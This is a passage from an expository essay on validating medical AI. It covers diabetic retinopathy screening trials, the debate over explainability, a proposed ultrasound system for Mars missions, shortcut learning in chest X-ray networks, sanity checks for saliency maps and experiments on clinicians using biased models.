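That is far below the 96% in the American trial, where staff could retake pictures and, if those failed, widen the patient's pupils with eye drops. The Karlsburg staff could do neither once they had submitted the images, because Hunfeld and colleagues wanted to imitate a busy practice with no eye doctor. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants passed on the first attempt, which is almost the Karlsburg figure. The patients and cameras differed, so the similarity may be partly chance, but it suggests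 that retakes and eye drops matter a great deal.

Practice also affects how many pictures are rejected. A medical student who took some of the pictures had 46.9% rejected on the first day and none by the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, the student's rejection rate rose to 18.8%.

The missing results were spread unevenly. Staff failed to get a full set of pictures for about a third of patients with severe retinopathy, so a sensitivity based only on usable pictures leaves out many of the sickest people. Among patients with a result, IDx-DR agreed with the examining eye doctor's grade in 54.2% of cases, gave a more severe grade in 41.0% and a milder one in 4.8%. Some of the disagreement must come from the doctors, since only one examined each patient and even specialists often disagree about where mild disease ends and moderate disease begins. But 30.5% of the patients the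 doctors found free of retinopathy received a positive result, which would worry many people needlessly.

Google's system has a much longer record in India, where it has screened over 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), specialists graded a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. The system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%. It graded the few cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral. With 146 severe or proliferative cases in the sample, this rules out a rate of missed referrals above about 2%. The study left out images on which the graders could not reach a consensus, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The system also rejected 20.9% of images here, including nearly a third of the images from people over 60.

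A screening system can also fail by accepting images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a system in Indian public clinics that accepted nearly every eye, although human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, often because of cataracts. The system also missed about three quarters of the cases of swelling at the centre of the retina.

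Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* summarises the largest comparison, a 2025 study of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in England. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases, about the same as the human graders who see the images first (96.4%). Because there were 1,978 such cases, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, compared with nearly five for the sensitivity in the IDx-DR trial. But the systems' false-alarm rates for people with no retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. A health service could choose well between these systems without understanding how any of them works, as long as it has an archive of labelled images on which to compare them.

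### Lithium and other unexplained treatments

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. The best-known argument against requiring explainability is that doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadies a patient's mood, and surgeons perform gastric bypasses without fully understanding why they work. Trials show that these treatments help, and doctors accept that as sufficient.

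Another reason to accept opaque models is that explanations in medicine have often been wrong. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the plausible theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. If a trial is better evidence than a theory, choosing a readable model over a more accurate opaque one harms patients. Suppose the readable model detects 80% of cases and the opaque one 87%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the readable model would miss 70 more.

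I think the argument is right about what trials can establish, but the results of a network's trial apply to fewer settings than those of a drug trial. One philosopher whom Blackman and Veerapen quote objects that a drug's effects usually carry over from the trial to ordinary hospitals, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city, and gives the Thai clinics as an example. Poor lighting can affect a network's results, but it doesn't change how lithium works. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the training data, and that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in those data just as with the participants in a drug trial. That works for age and ethnicity, but it wouldn't have helped much in Karlsburg, where the results depended on pupil size, eye drops and how recently the photographer had practised. A clinic can measure those things too, but only if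 it knows they matter, and the surest way to find out is a local trial.

Another objection is that an accurate diagnosis doesn't help patients who never act on it. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most of the evidence concerns accuracy, not what happens to patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, however, describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients who got an immediate referral from the AI went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human reading. In a trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. Neither result depends on anyone understanding the network, but both measure attendance rather than whether patients kept their sight.

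Blackman and Veerapen think most medical AI doesn't need explanations, but they make an exception for opaque systems that decide on their own, because patients have a right to fair procedures. IDx-DR decides on its own, and its lesion detectors partly address this concern, although a patient who gets only the final result benefits little from them.

### Why a trial was possible

Trials could replace explanations here because of several favourable conditions, which have little to do with the software.

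Diabetes is so common, affecting some 589 million adults, that ten ordinary practices could find 198 people with undiagnosed eye disease in about six months. The task is also stable. Doctors have known the signs of retinopathy for more than a century, the signs are the same in all ethnic groups, and the developers could specify the camera. If the software changes, the manufacturer can repeat the trial, although this is expensive.

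Diabetic eye disease also has an agreed reference standard. The grading scale and the reading centre existed long before IDx-DR, and drug trials had relied on them. The Karlsburg results show that the boundary between mild and moderate disease is blurred, but specialists agree well enough on severe disease for a trial to count the cases a system misses.

Finally, an error seldom causes harm immediately. A patient whom the system wrongly clears can be screened again in a year. If misses were independent, a system that misses 12.6% of cases would miss the same patient twice in a row only 1.6% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a cloudy lens or damage outside the frame will still be there next year, but a second screening still helps a lot. The delay before harm also makes the trial ethical, because the researchers can use the reference grades to find missed patients and treat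 them in time.

### An ultrasound probe on the way to Mars

None of these conditions hold on a long space mission. Crews near Earth rarely include a medical officer, but they can talk to doctors on the ground and come home in an emergency. A crew on the way to Mars can do neither quickly enough. Vlontzos and colleagues propose an ultrasound system for such missions. An ultrasound probe weighs less than a kilogram and, unlike an X-ray machine, emits no ionising radiation, but getting a useful picture takes an expert.

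Their software would therefore guide the crew member's hand. One program would break the examination into tasks and assign them to other programs, which would guide the probe to a standard view, find anatomical landmarks, take measurements from them and work out a diagnosis. As with IDx-DR's lesion detectors, a person could check some of the intermediate results. Someone with basic training might notice, for example, if the software had put the edge of the heart in the wrong place.

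Nobody could run a trial like the one for IDx-DR on the complete system during real missions. If each of four crew members had a one in 20 chance of developing a condition during a mission, there would be an average of one case every five missions, so collecting 198 cases would take about 990 missions. The task also isn't stable, because weightlessness and cosmic radiation may change the body in ways that doctors don't yet know, and there is no agreed reference for diagnosing such changes. A wrong diagnosis could kill the patient before anybody could correct it.

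Engineers can still test parts of the system on Earth. Hundreds of beginners could try the guidance software on volunteers while experts judge whether the images are usable. Engineers could test the diagnosis on hospital patients with known diseases. Vlontzos and colleagues would also standardise the equipment's settings, since two doctors who set up the same machine differently can get quite different images of the same patient, and calibrate the models to the crew's genetic background and physical traits. These steps would remove some causes of distribution shift, but not the effects of the voyage itself.

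For those, they propose a detector that flags unusual measurements, much like the monitors for unfamiliar runway pictures. The detector would be hard to calibrate. If it learned what is normal from patients on Earth, it might flag every astronaut, because weightlessness alone alters the body. If it kept adjusting to each astronaut's latest scans, it might treat a slow, harmful change as normal.

A feedback process would use flagged cases to update the models on board. With no specialist in the crew, the update would have to wait for doctors on Earth to label the cases, and they may never have seen the condition either. The updated model would not have been tested in a trial.

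The fallback is a set of rules that physicians write in advance. Vlontzos and colleagues want it to use no learned or inferred information, so that it can guarantee a basic level of care if everything else fails. This would exclude a rule that begins "if the scan shows fluid around the heart" if a network has to find the fluid. The rules would have to rely on things the crew can measure or observe directly, such as temperature, pulse, blood pressure and the location of any pain.

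Such rules are readable, and engineers can verify that the software always follows them. But the physicians will base them on patients on Earth. If radiation or weightlessness changes what a fast pulse indicates, the software may give the wrong treatment even though it follows the rule exactly. In a Thai clinic, by contrast, the fallback for a doubtful picture was a specialist in another town, who could examine the patient and reconsider the diagnosis.

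## Chest X-ray models and tests of their explanations

Hospitals keep large archives of chest X-rays, along with the reports radiologists wrote about them. Researchers have used these archives to train networks to detect pneumonia and other diseases. Several of the networks learned shortcuts, so chest X-rays are a good case for testing whether explanations expose shortcuts and whether people who see the explanations make fewer mistakes.

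### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The team trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new X-rays from all three systems.

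The results below are AUC (area under the curve) values. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within either of the hospitals it had trained on, so the 0.931 is misleading and the drop to 0.815 is not good evidence that the network failed to cope with a new hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, however, so its score is uncertain.

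A rule that ranks patients only by hospital gets an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed X-rays. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it come from the NIH. Given a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks them correctly about 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of the time. Both X-rays come from the same hospital about 25% of the time, and counting half of those ties as correct brings the total to about 86%.

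To test whether a network would exploit this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.641 on those from Indiana. Testing on data from the same sources as the training data, which is the usual practice, therefore gave the network a higher score for using the shortcut.

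A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heat maps of its evidence highlighted the small metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have removed the shortcut, because most parts of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

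A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients every time, and the researchers found out why only by looking through the X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so even a network built for a single hospital could have used differences between the scanners as a shortcut for predicting it.

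### Swapping the markers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on chest X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did the same to find out what such a network learns. They took 408 positive X-rays from a collection gathered mostly from scientific papers and websites, and the negatives from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. When they tested the network on X-rays from a region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance.

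Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the markers by swapping them between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. The odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Although this test used only one pair of images, it is much stronger evidence that the network relied on the markers than a saliency map is, because the researchers changed the markers and measured the result.

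Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that partly relies on the patient's sex will do well at both.

Medical treatment creates a similar problem. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung, by inserting a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled pneumothorax therefore show a drain, which is easier to see than the air. A network that relies on drains may work at every hospital but still miss newly arrived emergency patients, who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis.

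### Labels taken from written reports

The labels in these archives came from radiologists' written reports, not from a new reading of each image. In Indiana, people read the reports and assigned the labels. At the NIH, software did this using language rules written by hand. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 Mount Sinai reports by hand, then trained a program on the words and word pairs in them to label the rest. Hernias were so rare that any report containing the word "hernia" counted as positive, even if it said "no hernia".

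Even a program that reads radiologists' reports without error needs a rule for doubtful cases. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned the disease as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other hospitals. Zech and colleagues think this rule and the many patients too ill to leave the ward partly explain Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate. If "pneumonia" means something different at each hospital, a network can match the labels better by recognising the hospital. A radiologist's report also isn't a full diagnosis, because doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as X-rays.

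When a disease is uncommon, even a small error rate in labelling can make a large share of the positive labels false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that the labelling program misses 10% of them and wrongly labels 5% of the others as having it. The program then labels 135 patients as having pneumonia, but 45 of them, a third, do not have it. Measured against these labels, a network that detected pneumonia perfectly would appear to find only 90 of 135 cases, or 67%, and would score lower than a network that had learned to reproduce the program's mistakes.

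*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests across four public collections in which no network design performed consistently when the data source changed, mainly because of the data rather than the design. This suggests that engineers should examine a collection before they train anything on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks that are each limited to a single kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive pictures from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The tests revealed both cues in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. The method can only detect cues that researchers have already thought to test for.

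### From gradients to a heat map

The simplest saliency map shows how much the network's score S for a disease would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

For example, a picture might have two pixels, one on a marker with brightness m and one in the lung with brightness l, and a score S = 4m + l. Raising m by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04, while raising l by the same amount raises it by 0.01. The map shows these slopes, (4, 1), so the marker is four times as bright on it as the lung. For a real network, a computer calculates the slopes for every pixel in one backward pass, the same calculation used to adjust the network in training.

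Slopes can mislead when the network's response levels off. Suppose instead that

S = min(1, 4m) + l, with m = 0.8 and l = 0.3

The first term has already reached its maximum, so a slight change in the marker does not change the score. The map is (0, 1) and shows only the lung. Yet removing the marker would lower the score by 1, while blacking out the lung would lower it by only 0.3.

The integrated gradients method deals with this by gradually changing a comparison picture, usually a black one, into the real picture. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The marker's slope is 4 until m reaches 0.25 and 0 after that, so its average is 4 × 0.25/0.8 = 1.25. Multiplying this by the marker's total change of 0.8 gives 1, compared with 0.3 for the lung.

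The result depends on the comparison picture. If that picture already contained a marker of brightness 0.8, the marker would get a score of 0. DeGrave and colleagues therefore averaged the results over many comparison pictures of patients without COVID-19.

Another popular method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at one of the network's last layers, where each number summarises a large area of the image. Its maps are coarse, but they look much less noisy than maps that score individual pixels.

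### Scrambling the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

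Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps throughout. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Some of the maps looked very like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained network.

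In a second test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Some of these well-known results depend on how the test is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object and passed. It also passed on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which required only that scrambling the network change a map as much as switching to a different patient would. An engineer should therefore run the test on the network and task in question instead of looking up whether a method has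 passed.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' marks

Arun and colleagues also compared eight kinds of saliency map with areas that experts had marked on X-rays. Their score combines precision and recall over all the pixels, and a perfect map scores 1. As a simple baseline, they averaged the marked areas from the training and validation images and used that average as the map for every patient.

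| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For both diseases, XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average map, which contains no information about the patient, but it failed the scrambling test. None of the eight methods met all the study's criteria, which also included giving similar maps for two networks trained separately on the same task.

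Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate disease when a doctor needs to know where it is. That network did better than saliency maps partly because it learned from images on which experts had marked the diseased areas. Marking these areas takes much longer than recording whether disease is present. Saliency maps are appealing largely because they don't need such marks.

A map may match the experts' marks poorly because it is wrong, or because it correctly shows that the network used something other than the disease. If a network relies on a metal token, for example, an accurate map should highlight the token and fail this comparison. The comparison is a fair test of maps used for finding disease, but it can't measure faithfulness, meaning how well a map shows what influenced the network.

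Engineers have to change the picture to measure whether a saliency map is faithful. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) divides each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid and runs the network 256 times, covering a different square each time. If the map is faithful, covering its brightest squares should change the answer most. The study also makes two comparisons against radiologists' marks. It tested medical vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and all of them failed at least one of the three tests. The conventional chest X-ray classifiers used for comparison passed all three, so the criticism of saliency maps shouldn't extend to every network.

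The covering test also has weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, lists choices that affect the result, including the size of the patches and what replaces them. The network may also react to the alteration itself, as with the blurred runway pictures.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered X-rays so subtly that experts trying to identify the altered ones were right less than 44.8% of the time. They lowered the AUC of a commercial product's prototype by 8.6% without affecting the saliency maps, so a doctor looking at those maps would have had no warning that the predictions had become less accurate.

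### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help people catch a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

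The participants first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six with AI predictions, which were reasonably accurate for three patients and deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also got heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

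Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, and even that could be chance, since the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment shows that the maps were far from a reliable safeguard, even though highlighting the bones of a patient with suspected pneumonia is about as clear a warning as a saliency map can give. It doesn't prove that they were useless, because the interval includes a sizeable benefit.

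On these figures, a hospital using predictions without maps would lose accuracy overall if more than about one prediction in five came from a biased model. With maps, the limit would be about one in three, though this difference may also be due to chance. Real models are seldom biased as crudely as the ones in the experiment. The participants read case descriptions instead of treating patients, and few of them would have had a radiologist's experience with X-rays.

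A different experiment suggests that saliency maps also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence about how explanations affect people is much weaker than the evidence about networks.

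### Readable models, reassurance and debugging

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the user doesn't know which. A model that adds up points for age, temperature and hospital needs no separate explanation. If it gave three points for "Mount Sinai", a doctor would notice and could remove them. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate.

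That argument is persuasive for data whose columns already mean something, but individual pixels have no such meaning. Rudin and others have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and base their answer on the similarities. A doctor can see which example the network used, but can't always tell which shared features made the two match. IDx-DR's separate lesion detectors are a similar partial solution. The case for readable models is therefore weaker for X-rays than for patient records, at least until such networks have been through comparable trials.

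Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raise a different objection to current explanations, that they can falsely reassure people. A bright patch over the lung shows where the network found its evidence but not what it found there. A doctor who expects pneumonia will tend to assume that the network detected pneumonia, when it may have responded to a drain crossing the same area. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough testing. *To explain or not to explain?* similarly cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network.

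Developers can use an unreliable explanation more safely than doctors can. When a map highlighted the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them and measured the effect. If the map had been wrong, they would have lost only a little time. A doctor with a patient waiting can't run that experiment, and a wrong map may lead to a wrong diagnosis. The National Academies' comparison with debuggers fits the developers' use well.

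The debugging argument is weaker because explanations can falsely reassure developers too. Developers can test a suspicious marker that a map highlights, but they may stop looking for problems if it highlights only the lung. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen even when the calculation is correct. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) want explanations to help certify engineering systems, but they warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation themselves.

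Editing X-rays may be a better way to debug a network than using maps. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single disease to a real X-ray, so that developers can check whether the network's scores for other diseases also rise. Training on the edited X-rays largely removed the shortcuts this test had found. However, the retrained network still overestimated pneumonia in X-rays with an added lung mass. Retraining also introduced a new shortcut: the network tended to miss one disease when another was present, because the program had only added one disease at a time. The developers needed labelled X-rays to discover this.

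### Machines that work without a reader

The findings about shortcuts should also apply to autonomous machines, because shortcuts arise from how people assemble data rather than from anything medical. If a rover team had plenty of pictures of firm ground from Mars but took its pictures of soft sand at a test site on Earth, a network could separate the two by the colour of the light or the camera, just as the COVID-19 networks could separate their sources. It would then score almost perfectly on a test set drawn from the same places. The same could happen if engineers took data on ordinary driving from the road and data on crashes from a simulator.

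The experiment by Zech and colleagues suggests making the dangerous cases equally common in every source. The team would need pictures of both kinds of ground from both planets. Its test score would probably fall, as the networks' scores did when pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, but it would better predict performance somewhere new. If the team can't get pictures of soft sand on Mars, no explanation method will make up for the missing pictures.

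Tests of whether a saliency map depends on the network also apply to autonomous systems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) runs the scrambling and shuffled-label tests on networks that draw boxes around objects, like the ones that find runways. The chest X-ray scores don't transfer, because pneumonia has blurred edges and can spread across a lung, while a runway or a satellite has sharp corners that maps might match better. Engineers can also swap or erase objects in camera images, much as researchers have done with driving models to check whether a stated reason affects the car's path.

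The experiment with clinicians depends on a person reading the explanation map before anyone acts. Nobody does this when a rover chooses its path or a satellite approaches another, and a car that processes ten pictures a second leaves no time for it. Explanations therefore can't prevent mistakes this way on those machines, however good they are. A pilot who approves a runway picture is in a position closer to the clinicians', but the 11-point loss may not be the same in a cockpit.

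Engineers and regulators read explanations earlier, when engineers debug the network and when a regulator reviews the safety case. They have more time than a doctor and can ask for further tests, but a map that looks right may reassure them too. A developer who submits saliency maps as evidence should therefore also submit the results of tests that scramble the network and alter the pictures.

Engineers might replace the human reader with software that stops the machine whenever the map's brightest area lies outside the runway or the road. This software would need the same evidence as any other runtime monitor, including enough labelled mistakes to measure how many it catches. It could miss mistakes because maps can stay the same while accuracy falls, as happened with the commercial prototype.
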